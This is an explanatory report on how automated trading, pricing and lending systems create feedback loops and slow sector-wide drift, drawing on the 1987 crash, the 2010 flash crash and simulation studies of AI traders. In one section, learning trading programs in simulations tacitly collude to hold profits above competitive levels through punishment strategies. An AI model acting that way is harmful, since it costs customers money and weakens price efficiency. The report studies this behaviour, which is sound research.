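# Algorithms that steer whole economic sectors and the risk of unintended drift

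## How an automated system can steer a whole sector

In many parts of the economy, software now makes decisions that managers, traders and clerks used to make, such as what a flat rents for, which seller appears first in a search, which power station runs in the next hour, and how many crates a warehouse orders. Each decision is small, and firms usually have good reasons for handing it over, since the software is quicker, cheaper and often more accurate. Across a whole sector, though, these decisions can together change who gets paid, which firms survive and what gets built, even if nobody intended it.

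An automated decision system is software that makes a decision or effectively settles it, even if a person still approves the result. It may be a fixed formula, such as a rule to sell shares when prices fall, or an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a chain of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. Many of these systems have an objective function, a quantity they are designed to maximise or minimise, such as profit or forecasting error. In the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, the economist Anton Korinek argues that programs are no longer mere tools and increasingly "take on agency" in the economy, and observes that machine-learning algorithms determine a growing number of corporate decisions. The second point holds whether or not programs have agency, since even a simple formula can move a market.

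In a feedback loop, a system's decisions change the data or prices it uses for its next decisions. If a shop's ordering software orders less of a slow-selling product, the shop will record fewer sales of it next month, partly because the shelf was empty, and the software will order less again. When loops like this operate in many firms, they can produce sector-wide drift, a gradual change in who gets paid, who survives or what gets built. This change results from how the sector's automated systems make decisions, without anyone having chosen it.

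Drift differs from a crash mainly in speed, which makes it harder to notice. A crash takes minutes or hours. In the flash crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and an official inquiry followed. Drift takes years, and no single day of it looks alarming. There is also no baseline to measure it against, because nobody can observe which firms would have survived under a different rule. Drift is therefore easy to miss and easy to allege without proof. The most sweeping version of the worry is the "production web", a hypothetical economy of automated firms that mostly supply one another. So far it is an argument about how drift could happen, and nobody has observed it.

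### Four channels

Setting prices is the most direct way to steer a sector. Suppose a pricing program lowers what suppliers receive by 3%. At first, this only moves money from sellers to buyers. But while a supplier with a 10% margin stays in business, one with a 2% margin now loses money on each sale and closes after a year or two. Firms considering entry see the lower price and stay out. A program that holds prices up has the opposite effect and may attract more capacity than customers need.

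Software that ranks or selects suppliers affects a sector by changing how many orders each supplier gets. Suppose a seller has fixed costs of $140,000 a year and earns $5 on each of 30,000 orders, for a total of $150,000. If the software moves this seller slightly down the page and a tenth of the orders go elsewhere, income falls to $135,000 and the business no longer covers its costs. The sellers who remain learn what raises their ranking and invest in that, whether or not buyers value it. A new seller with no sales history may never rank high enough to build one.

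Lending scores, trading programs and index rules direct capital, and they affect firms by changing the terms on which those firms can raise money. After the crash of 1987, the Los Angeles Times (1988) explained that if share prices stay low, raising equity costs more, and investment in plant, equipment and new ventures suffers. A company that needs $100 million must issue 5 million new shares at $20 each, but 10 million at $10. At the lower price, its existing owners give up a larger share of future profits to build the same factory, so some factories are no longer worth building.

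Systems that order and dispatch physical goods determine how much each producer's capacity is used, which in turn affects where money goes. A power plant that a dispatch program runs for 4,000 hours a year can spread its fixed costs over twice as many hours as one that runs for 2,000. If the hours fall, the owner puts off maintenance and eventually retires the plant. Ordering software affects a component maker in a similar way, since the maker expands when orders surge and lays people off when they stop.

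In all four channels, the software's decision is quick and easy to reverse, while entry, exit and investment are slow and often permanent. Restoring an algorithm's earlier settings does not reopen a foundry that closed after two bad years.

### Loop gain

How much a feedback loop matters depends on its loop gain, the size of the further change that one unit of change causes after one trip round the loop. Suppose that share prices fall by 1% for some outside reason, and that each 1% fall triggers automatic sales that push prices down by a further g%. The first round of sales adds g%. That fall triggers more sales, which add g × g%, and so on. The total is

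1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g) per cent.

The original 1% becomes 2% when g is 0.5, 10% when g is 0.9, and 20% when g is 0.95, so a small increase in g can make an already strong loop dangerous. Once g reaches 1, each round is at least as large as the one before and the sum has no limit. Real prices eventually stop falling for reasons this arithmetic leaves out: sellers run out of things to sell, bargain hunters arrive, or the exchange stops trading.

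For a selling rule, g is the value of the assets that the rule sells for each 1% fall in price, multiplied by how far each dollar of sales pushes the price down. The first quantity grows as more investors adopt the rule. An investor who adopts the rule can see its terms but usually has little idea of either quantity.

Whether the loop produces a crash or drift depends on how long one trip around it takes. If g is 0.9 and a trip takes a minute, most of the tenfold fall happens within half an hour. If a trip takes a year, because it involves closures and new construction, the change has reached only a little over half its eventual size after six years. A measurement taken then would seriously underestimate the full effect.

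### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

The US stock market crash of October 1987 is the best-documented early case of a strong loop, and the rule involved was very simple by present standards. It came from portfolio insurance, a strategy for large investors, mainly pension funds, that wanted to gain from a rising market while limiting their losses in a falling one. Computer models calculated how much of a fund to hold in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market, and the fund sold as prices fell. The firms that ran the strategy mostly sold stock index futures, contracts on the value of a whole index, because these were faster and cheaper to trade than shares. Index arbitrageurs then bought the cheapened futures and sold the underlying shares, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market.

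The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), often called the Brady commission, gave figures for this loop. Under a typical model, insurers had to sell more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. Such rules covered between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. On Wednesday 14 October, a bad trade figure and a proposed tax on takeovers set prices falling, and by Friday's close the market was down about 10%. On the lower estimate of the sums insured, insurers should by then have sold at least $12 billion of shares under their models, but they had sold less than $4 billion.

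Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, notes that a newspaper had warned on 12 October that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". Aggressive traders could work out what the insurers still had to sell, and they sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. Their selling raised the loop gain above what the insurers' formula alone would have produced.

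On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of stock that day, over 40% of futures volume excluding the exchange's market makers. Three of them also sold just under $2 billion of shares, out of about $21 billion traded on the New York exchange. Over the whole episode the formulas called for sales of $20 billion to $30 billion, and the task force concluded that prices must fall dramatically under such pressure. It also recorded a slower effect. Before October, funds that had bought the strategy typically put more money into shares because they expected to be able to get out quickly, and this helped push prices up.

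*Stock Market Crashes* (1993), from the Boston Fed, called this account, the "cascade theory", perhaps the most widely held view of the crash, but Carlson describes regulators who interpreted the same week differently. The Securities and Exchange Commission pointed to the speed and concentration of the insurers' selling, and to buyers who held back because they could not tell how much more selling was to come. An inquiry by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, accepted that the strategy contributed but denied that it explained the size of the fall. The futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), went further and held that the cascade theory described at most a brief realignment between futures and share prices, which was a result of the general fall in values rather than its cause.

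One sceptical argument that deserves weight is that a selling rule used by American pension funds looks like a poor explanation for the international pattern of the October 1987 crash. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, found that 19 of 23 national markets fell by more than 20%, that the US decline was the fifth smallest in local currency, and that several Asian markets dropped sharply on 19 October before New York opened. But the US market had already lost about a tenth of its value in the previous three trading days, so the order of events that Monday does not settle which markets were following which.

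The other argument is that portfolio insurers sold too little to cause the crash. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with the strategy, pointed out that insurers' sales on 19 October came to only 0.2% of the value of the US market. By the usual reckoning, selling 1% of the market's value lowers prices by about 1%, so these sales could not explain a fall of a fifth.

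Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) reply in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* that the conventional method extrapolates incorrectly from single shares to the whole market. They measure time by trading activity instead of by the clock, and estimate that this "business time" runs about 225 times faster in the market as a whole than in a typical less liquid share. By this measure, selling 5% of one day's volume in index futures is like selling 5% of a share's daily volume every day for 225 days. Using a price formula fitted to about 400,000 orders from 2001 to 2005, they estimate that the insurers' sales in 1987 caused a fall of 16.77%. The conventional method predicts a fall of 0.63%, and the actual fall was 32%.

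Given those figures, the dispute is about the size of g, the loop gain. If the outside shock is whatever the sales do not explain, the loop's share of the total fall equals g. Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate implies that g was about 0.5, so the rule roughly doubled the fall. The conventional estimate implies about 0.02, so the rule added almost nothing. Kyle and Obizhaeva's model has an uneven record on other crashes, though. It predicts a 46% fall for 1929, when prices fell by 25%, and a 0.6% fall for the 2010 flash crash, when they fell by 5%. Kyle also served on the task force's staff. The rule most likely worsened a fall that other causes had begun, but nobody has established by how much.

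There is less controversy about how the rule failed its own users. In *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, Rubinstein (1988) wrote that the crash undermined two preconditions of every such programme, low trading costs and prices that move without gaps. Both hold when one fund sells alone, but not when a large part of the market follows the same formula on the same morning.

### Models that change their own data

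The 1987 formula was fixed, but many current systems are retrained on newer data, so the loop can change the rule as well as the price. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) supplied the standard theory in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative when acting on it influences the outcome it predicts. Their leading example is a bank that judges an applicant likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, traffic forecasts alter traffic, and share-price forecasts alter trading and hence prices.

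The usual remedy for a model that no longer fits is to retrain it on recent data. A simplified example of a bank illustrates the effect, using the equations that Perdomo and colleagues apply to a biased coin. Suppose 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B would default if the bank used no model. The first model predicts exactly those rates. The bank then charges group A more and group B less, and for each percentage point that a prediction is above or below 50%, the true default rate shifts 0.3 points in the same direction. Group A's rate rises to 63%. After the bank retrains, the model predicts 63%, and the true rate rises to 63.9%. The process settles at about 64.3% for group A and 35.7% for group B, widening the gap between them from 20 points to almost 29.

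The calculation is the same as for loop gain, so the original 10 points above one half have become 10/(1 − 0.3), or about 14.3. At the end, an auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find an excellent model. Nobody at the bank chose to widen the gap, and the auditor could not tell from the latest data that the model had widened it.

Retraining does not always settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, where the symbols have the following meanings:

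- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. The shift is an "earth mover's distance": the least work that would turn one distribution into the other, if both were heaps of soil.
- β measures how sharply the slope of the model's error can change when the settings or the data change by one unit. A large β means that a small shift in the data pulls hard on the settings.
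- γ measures how steeply the error curves upwards around its lowest point. A large γ means that the data pin the best setting down firmly.

The condition is equivalent to εβ/γ being below 1. This quantity is an upper limit on the fraction of any difference between two models that remains after one round of retraining, so it plays the same role as g does for prices. Above 1, convergence is no longer guaranteed, and some systems never settle. For example, if all drivers believe a traffic forecast that predicts a jam, they stay away and the road is clear. After retraining on the clear road, the model predicts no jam, so everyone comes and the road jams, and the forecast keeps alternating for ever.

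A system can settle on a bad setting. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Retraining converges, as the theorem guarantees, but to the setting with the largest possible error on the data that results from using the model. Minimising that error is not a safe goal either. In the bank example, the setting with the lowest squared error predicts 75% default for group A and 25% for group B. Those predictions are wrong, but the resulting interest rates push the groups' default rates so far apart that outcomes become easier to forecast.

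These results come from theory and from a simulation in which Perdomo and colleagues started with real credit records and modelled how applicants would respond. They show that the mechanism is sound, but the size of ε for an actual lender has to be measured.

### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Portfolio insurance did its damage because many funds ran similar models. This is an example of algorithmic monoculture, in which many firms rely on the same or very similar algorithms, so their decisions and errors coincide. The usual worry is that these firms, like a single crop exposed to a pest, will do well until a shock hits them all at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

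In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm from an outside vendor. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest candidate on its list who is still available. Social welfare is the total quality of the two people hired.

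The theorem has two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice on either list must still be better on average than the second choice on that list. If the two rankings are equally accurate, the firm that chooses second then gains more from using an independent ranking than from moving one place down the first firm's list. Second, a firm choosing second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the evaluators and that each firm is better off adopting, whatever its rival does. Yet both firms would do better if neither adopted it.

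The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well by adopting it or keeping its own human evaluator. When both firms use the algorithm, each therefore does exactly as well as a firm with a human evaluator facing an algorithmic rival. That is worse than facing a rival with a human evaluator, because the more accurate rival takes the best candidate first more often. So both firms are worse off than if they both used human evaluators. If the algorithm is then made very slightly more accurate, adopting it becomes strictly the best choice for each firm, even though both would still do better if neither adopted it. The authors compare this to Braess' paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

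The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are modest. In one, with three candidates and normally distributed errors, sharing an algorithm lowers welfare by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's payoff is 0.551 instead of 0.552. If the shared algorithm is much more accurate, the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of independence, and under Plackett–Luce, a standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. More relevant to drift, Kleinberg and Raghavan remark in their conclusion that such losses can persist at a low level without any shock to draw attention to them. Each firm that checked would find, correctly, that the algorithm outperforms its own staff.

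In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that, for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private advice, the best achievable welfare is at most twice what firms reach when each looks after itself. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the author of the 2021 paper is Jon.) The proof assumes that candidates never have negative value and that rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If the advice is badly biased, the bound fails and the loss can be unlimited. They find the result reassuring, and it does rule out collapse in this model, but a sector could still lose half its achievable value, which would put it in serious trouble.

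Another reply is that the effect of sharing an algorithm depends on what information it contains. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) reports simulations of hiring in which firms share a score that averages the separate estimates they would otherwise have made. This pooled score can match or beat independent judgement, because each decision uses every firm's information instead of just one firm's. On this view, sharing is harmless in itself, and the loss comes from replacing many independent estimates with one. A single customer is poorly placed to find out whether a vendor's product pools its customers' knowledge or displaces it.

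## Automated trading, from the 2010 flash crash to AI agents

Portfolio insurers in 1987 sold because prices were falling. The program at the centre of the flash crash of 6 May 2010 sold regardless of price, at a rate based on how much others were trading. Both followed simple rules, whereas newer trading programs learn their own rules or reason in words. Researchers have so far studied these newer programs mostly in simulated markets.

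### Twenty minutes in May 2010

The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission published joint findings on the crash in September 2010. By the early afternoon of 6 May, worries about Greek government debt had already pushed US shares down, and many of the standing offers to buy had disappeared. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The company set its program to target a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size had taken the company more than five hours, using a combination of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

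The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold very little at any moment. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts and began selling them at 2:41. With few other buyers, they mostly traded with one another, which the two agencies compared to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

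All this passing back and forth raised trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster. Suppose that each contract it sold changed hands n times. Each sale then added n contracts to the volume, and the program responded by selling 0.09n more. This 0.09n is the loop gain. If n is 1, the gain is 0.09 and hardly matters. If n is 5, the gain is 0.45 and the loop nearly doubles the pace of selling. If n is 10, the gain is 0.9 and the pace rises tenfold. These values of n are only illustrations, but they show the flaw in tying sales to volume. Trading volume usually indicates how much a market can absorb, but that afternoon much of it came from firms that kept almost none of what they bought.

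Between 2:41 and 2:45:27 the E-mini fell by more than 5%. Standing offers to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's circuit breaker, an automatic safeguard that pauses trading when prices move too far or too fast, detected that the next trades would breach its limit and stopped trading for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased during the pause and new buyers came in. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

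Individual shares took longer to recover, because many firms' systems had stopped trading when prices moved sharply. For some orders, the only quotes left were placeholders, which market makers had posted at prices so extreme that they never expected anyone to accept them. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

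### Corrections to the official account

The exchange's owner, CME Group, soon objected that the fund company's order had made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and that more than half of it had traded while prices were rising. The second point is the stronger challenge to the official account. The program followed the same rule during the fall and the recovery, so the rule alone cannot explain why prices fell. Kyle and Obizhaeva's price formula also suggests that the order was not the only cause, since it predicts a far smaller fall than the one that occurred. However, the formula accounts for an order's size but not for unusual speed, which was the main problem with this order.

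In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined the trading records account by account and identified 16 high-frequency traders. When prices fell, these firms kept trading as they did every day, buying a little, selling it quickly and keeping their holdings small. This normally helps other people trade, but on 6 May it meant that the firms could not absorb an order more than twenty times as large as the position they had built up by 2:41 p.m. They also took the last contracts at a given price before slower traders could, which pushed the price to the next level.

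So the high-frequency traders did not start the crash, although they probably made it steeper. This is more troubling than a malfunction would have been, because a supervisor who tested any of the 16 programs the day before would have seen it work as designed.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) added another cause, the breakdown of arbitrage between the E-mini and a large exchange-traded fund that follows the same index. Arbitrage normally carries selling from futures into the share market, as it did in 1987, so a seller of futures reaches buyers there too. When arbitrage stopped, the fund company was selling futures into a much smaller market than it thought.

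In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which meant placing E-mini sell orders that afternoon, worth up to about $200 million, that he never intended to fill, to make the market look weaker than it was. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The official findings had not mentioned him. His orders may have frightened off some buyers, but he had used the same technique on many other days without a crash. The most plausible account is that several ordinary strategies and a few improper ones were running at the same time in a market with few buyers, and the volume rule then accelerated the fall. Nobody has measured how much each of them contributed.

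### Traders that learn to hold back

The 2010 program followed a rule that its owner had chosen. A learning program finds its own rule, and in many of the experiments on AI traders it does so by Q-learning, a method of learning from trial and error which action pays best. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can recognise and a column for each action it can take. Each cell holds a Q-value, the program's running estimate of what that action earns in that situation. Most of the time the program takes the action with the highest Q-value, and now and then it tries one at random. It then updates the cell for the action it took:

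new Q-value = (1 − α) × old Q-value + α × reward.

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.1, a tenth of the new estimate comes from the latest result and the rest from the previous estimate. In games with many rounds, the program also adds to the reward an estimate of what the next situation will be worth, so it can learn that a profitable action now may cost it money later.

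Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several Q-learning algorithms each had some information about an asset's value. Other participants traded for unrelated reasons, which added noise to the price. If informed traders all trade heavily, the price quickly moves to the true value and their profit disappears. If they all hold back, they earn more in total, but each could earn still more by trading slightly more than the rest. In theory, this incentive leads them to compete. In the simulations, the algorithms kept their profits above the competitive level without communicating or being programmed to cooperate.

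This happened in two ways. When there was little noise, the traders learned what economists call a price-trigger strategy. Each one traded cautiously as long as the price stayed where it would be if everyone traded cautiously. If the price moved further than that, someone had probably traded aggressively, and the others then traded aggressively for a while, which wiped out the profit. A trader that deviated therefore gained once and lost afterwards, and its Q-values came to reflect this. Human cartels use the same method but usually have to agree on it first.

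Dou, Goldstein and Ji call the other mechanism, which involves no threat, artificial stupidity. It appears when there is so much noise that nobody can tell from the price who has traded aggressively. Large orders then bring large random gains and losses. After a lucky gain, the program's Q-value for a large order is too high, so it repeats the order and later results bring the estimate back down. After an unlucky loss, the Q-value is too low, so the program stops placing such orders and gets no further results that would correct the mistake. Over time, the program stops trading aggressively. Because every trader uses the same learning method, they all drop the same actions and end up trading cautiously and profitably.

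Any remedy has to deal with both mechanisms. Making prices noisier, or hiding who traded, would weaken the price trigger but strengthen the learning error. A regulator looking for evidence of punishment would find it only with the price trigger, though customers would lose money either way. The same difficulty arises with collusion by pricing software.

The damage would probably be slow, with no crash to draw attention to it. When informed traders hold back, share prices reflect less of what those traders know, and companies raise money on terms that fit their prospects less well. This would be sector-wide drift through the capital channel. So far the evidence for it is a simulation in which a few traders faced the same opponents over a very large number of rounds. Real traders enter, leave and change their methods, which should make both mechanisms harder to sustain.

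### Withdrawing from a fund

The same flaw in Q-learning can also hurt the programs' own investors. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank (ECB), compared Q-learning programs with language models in a simulated run on a mutual fund. The fund had 50 investors, of whom 30 could choose to withdraw early or stay. An investor who withdrew received 1. To pay out 1, the fund had to sell assets worth 1.25, because it was selling in a hurry, and those who stayed bore the difference. Each investor who stayed received

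2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where W is the number who withdrew and θ, between 0.4 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing.

If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 when nobody withdraws and about 0.79 when the other 29 do, so an investor should do whatever the others will do. The same is true whenever θ lies between 0.5 and about 0.77. In that range, as in a bank run, theory does not predict whether investors will stay or leave. Below it everyone should leave, and above it everyone should stay.

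After 500,000 rounds of training, the Q-learning programs all withdrew when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. An investor who expected each of the others to toss a coin would do the same. The language model, DeepSeek's R1, gave mixed answers within the uncertain range, even though each of the 30 investors received the same prompt. In the model's written reasoning, Anand and colleagues found that some investors stayed because they expected the others to settle on the better outcome. Others withdrew because they assumed the rest were equally likely to stay or withdraw, or because they were preparing for the worst.

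The two kinds of investor diverged much further after a small change to the fund's payoff. Instead of a steady return that grew with θ, the fund now paid the full return with probability θ and otherwise nothing. The average payoff was the same as before, so an investor who cared only about averages should have behaved the same way, and the language model did. The Q-learning programs, however, began to withdraw almost regardless of how well the fund was doing. When training continued long enough, the outcome in which everyone stayed was stable only if default was impossible.

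An example with their learning rate of 0.1 shows why. Suppose θ is 0.8, so that if nobody leaves, staying pays 2 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.6. If a program has an accurate Q-value of 1.6 for staying, one default lowers it to 1.44, and five in a row lower it to 0.94, below the certain 1 from withdrawing. Any given five rounds have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of all being defaults, but over many thousands of rounds such a run becomes likely. From then on the program withdraws, and it learns about staying only from random experiments, which grow rarer as training goes on. Its withdrawals also reduce what the remaining investors earn.

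Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. The same asymmetry made traders poorer here but richer in the study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji. Whether traders gain or lose depends on which action carries the random losses, and a firm choosing a learning method is unlikely to think about that.

If real investment programs had this bias, funds holding assets that are hard to sell would face withdrawals in good years as well as bad ones, so they would have to keep more cash and finance less. This argument rests on a simulation, but Anand and colleagues say trial-and-error learning is already common in algorithmic trading.

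The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because its prompt contained the payoff formula, while the Q-learning programs had to learn the payoffs by losing money. The results barely changed when the prompt left out the financial context, but they come from one model and three runs. A language model that had to infer a fund's condition from news reports and rumours might do worse.

### Language models in a herding experiment

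Economists have long suspected that bubbles grow because traders follow the crowd instead of acting on what they know. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, tests whether language models do the same by repeating an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London, in groups of eight. In each round, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The traders act one at a time. Each sees the price, what earlier traders did and a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and then buys, sells or does nothing.

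In the first version, the market maker, who sets the price, knows that every trader has a signal. The price starts at 50, rises to 70 after one purchase and reaches about 84 after two. A trader who then receives a bad signal should value the asset at only 70, and so should sell. Following the crowd is never profitable, because the price already reflects everything that earlier trades revealed.

In the second version, the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance that any trader has information, so two purchases raise the price only to about 58. A trader with a signal knows that there is news and that the earlier buyers probably had it too. Even after a bad signal, this trader should value the asset at about 69, so herding by buying against the signal is the profitable choice.

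Hansen and Lee gave the task to four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. They called a decision rational if the trader would buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one.

| | Models | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| First version, rational decisions | 61% | 46% |
| Second version, rational decisions | 97% | 51% |
| First version, trades against both signals | 0% | 3.4% |

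The models almost never followed the crowd, and in the first version, the few times they departed from their own signals, they went against it. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. But their definition of "rational" doesn't account for cases where herding would have been the better choice. These made up a little over a third of the decisions in the second version, and the models never herded. Much of their apparent independence came from ignoring the other traders.

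Their written reasoning confirms this. In nearly two-thirds of the passages, the model calculated the asset's value from its own signal alone, giving 70 for a good signal and 30 for a bad one. In one round, the price had fallen to 15.52 because earlier traders had mostly sold. One agent received a bad signal, valued the asset at 30 and bought, although the asset was worth about 7 if the earlier sellers had acted on their signals. Traders like this would slow both bubbles and justified falls in price.

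Firms would be unlikely to use a trading model without tuning it. Hansen and Lee therefore repeated the experiment and told the models when herding was the better choice, as a stand-in for a bank's tuning. The models then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. The share of decisions in which herding was the better choice also rose, from about a third to 82%. The likely reason is a feedback loop, in which each trader who joins the crowd makes the record of past trades more one-sided and so gives the next trader more reason to join. The headline result therefore describes untuned models, and firms that tune for profit will bring back some of the herding that those models avoided.

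In the original experiment, white stood for good news and blue for bad. Changing these to green for good and red for bad made little difference. The most worrying result was that when red meant good and green meant bad, a quarter of all decisions were plain errors, with models buying on bad news and selling on good. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 was hardly affected. All four models are now old, and current ones would probably cope with swapped colours. In real markets, the usual meaning of a signal can reverse in subtler ways. Good employment figures, for example, can lower share prices because investors expect higher interest rates. Nobody has yet shown how current models handle a reversal that the instructions do not spell out.

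### Bubbles in simulated markets

Herding is only one part of a bubble, and several studies in 2025 looked for full bubbles. In a classic type of laboratory market, people trade an asset whose expected dividends everyone knows, so they can calculate its value. They still often bid the price far above that value, and then it collapses. Henning and colleagues (2025) had language models trade in this type of market. The models mostly kept prices close to the asset's value and did not produce the large bubbles seen with human traders.

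Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) got results closer to human behaviour from a different experiment, in which traders forecast a price that depends on everyone's forecasts. In some markets a high forecast raises the price, as when people buy shares they expect to rise. In others it lowers the price, as when farmers plant more of a crop because they expect it to sell for more. People soon find the right price in the second kind of market, but in the first kind they overshoot and swing back. Language models showed the same difference when they could remember three past periods and their answers included plenty of randomness, though their forecasts differed less from one another than people's did.

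Lopez-Lira (2025) gave language models roles such as value investor, momentum trader and market maker, and let them trade. The market produced bubbles and reacted slowly to news. These results are less surprising because the models faithfully followed their instructions, which for some meant buying what had been rising.

These studies are more consistent than they appear from their headlines. Bubbles formed when prices depended on other traders' expectations or when some traders were instructed to follow trends, but not when models had full information about an asset's value and could calculate it. Real shares have no published true value, and real funds do follow trends. The absence of bubbles in the first study is therefore weak evidence about a market in which firms write the models' instructions.

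### Moving together without following

Hansen and Lee use "herding" to mean ignoring private information to copy others. A market can move just as violently without it. If two firms use the same model and it receives the same news, both may sell at the same moment although neither has seen what the other did. Researchers call this spurious herding. It is the trading version of algorithmic monoculture, and Hansen and Lee state that they did not study it.

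Two markets can have the same average error rate but very different risks of a mass sell-off. Suppose 100 traders each have a 10% chance of misreading news and selling. If their mistakes are independent, about 10 of them will sell, and the chance that 30 or more do so is negligible. If they all rely on one model that makes the same mistake everywhere, there is a 90% chance that nobody sells and a 10% chance that all 100 do. The average is 10 mistaken sellers in both cases, so a test that scores traders one by one, as the herding experiment does, would give both markets the same score.

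In the version with swapped colours, Claude 3.5 made the same mistake in every decision, rather than scattered mistakes that other traders could have absorbed. In another session, every Claude 3.5 agent declined to trade on a bad signal at a price of 30, because each had calculated a value of exactly 30. If all the buyers in a real market declined to trade at the same price, the market would lose its liquidity at that price.

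Identical models do not always act alike, however. The 30 investors in the ECB experiment used the same model and prompt, with the randomness setting at zero, and still split between staying and leaving. Because the problem had several defensible answers, tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change the reasoning. The two experiments suggest that copies of a model agree when a problem seems to have one obvious answer, even a wrong one, and diverge otherwise. If so, the danger is greatest when a model is confidently wrong, because its copies are likely to make the same mistake.

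Differences in information also help. When Anand and colleagues gave each investor a slightly different private reading of the fund's condition, the language-model investors all adopted the same kind of rule, withdrawing if the reading fell below a threshold. But their readings differed, so in one simulation 16 withdrew and 14 stayed. The Q-learning programs also avoided a full run, although they withdrew too often. Firms that buy their data from the same few vendors would lose some of this protection. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue that common data and fast reactions could make the switch from calm to crisis more abrupt, even if each system uses its information better than a person would.

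Central banks have begun to test for this. In April 2026 the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden told a parliamentary committee that its work with other authorities on AI trading agents would focus on herding, as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on one such effort, *Project Logos*.

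Logos will be a simulated financial market in which some asset managers follow fixed rules and others are language models. The researchers plan to observe how the language models interpret information, divide money among assets and respond to constraints over time, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. Measuring the similarity of decisions as well as their quality addresses a gap left by Hansen and Lee. The BIS project page, last updated on 4 June 2026, lists the work as ongoing and gives no results. The simulation's value will depend partly on whether its managers use different models, data and instructions, as real ones do to some extent. It could overstate how similar real managers' decisions would be if all the simulated ones share one model, or understate it if each has a carefully distinct role.

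### How much trading firms have handed over

Very few firms currently let AI agents trade, which limits how much all of this matters for now. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in UK finance, published their fourth survey of AI in the industry on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full version, which included the questions on agents. Of these 105, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

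Most of the agents have little freedom. Eighty percent of firms used them to support human decisions, and 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules. In response to a further question, 22% said they had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that could start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within the coming year, for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, making payments or approving outcomes for customers.

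These figures cover AI agents and exclude the older trading algorithms that have executed orders without human approval for decades, including the program of May 2010. The sample is also small, the firms reported on themselves, and large hedge funds based outside the UK may behave differently. Still, reporting on the largest firms agrees with the survey. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

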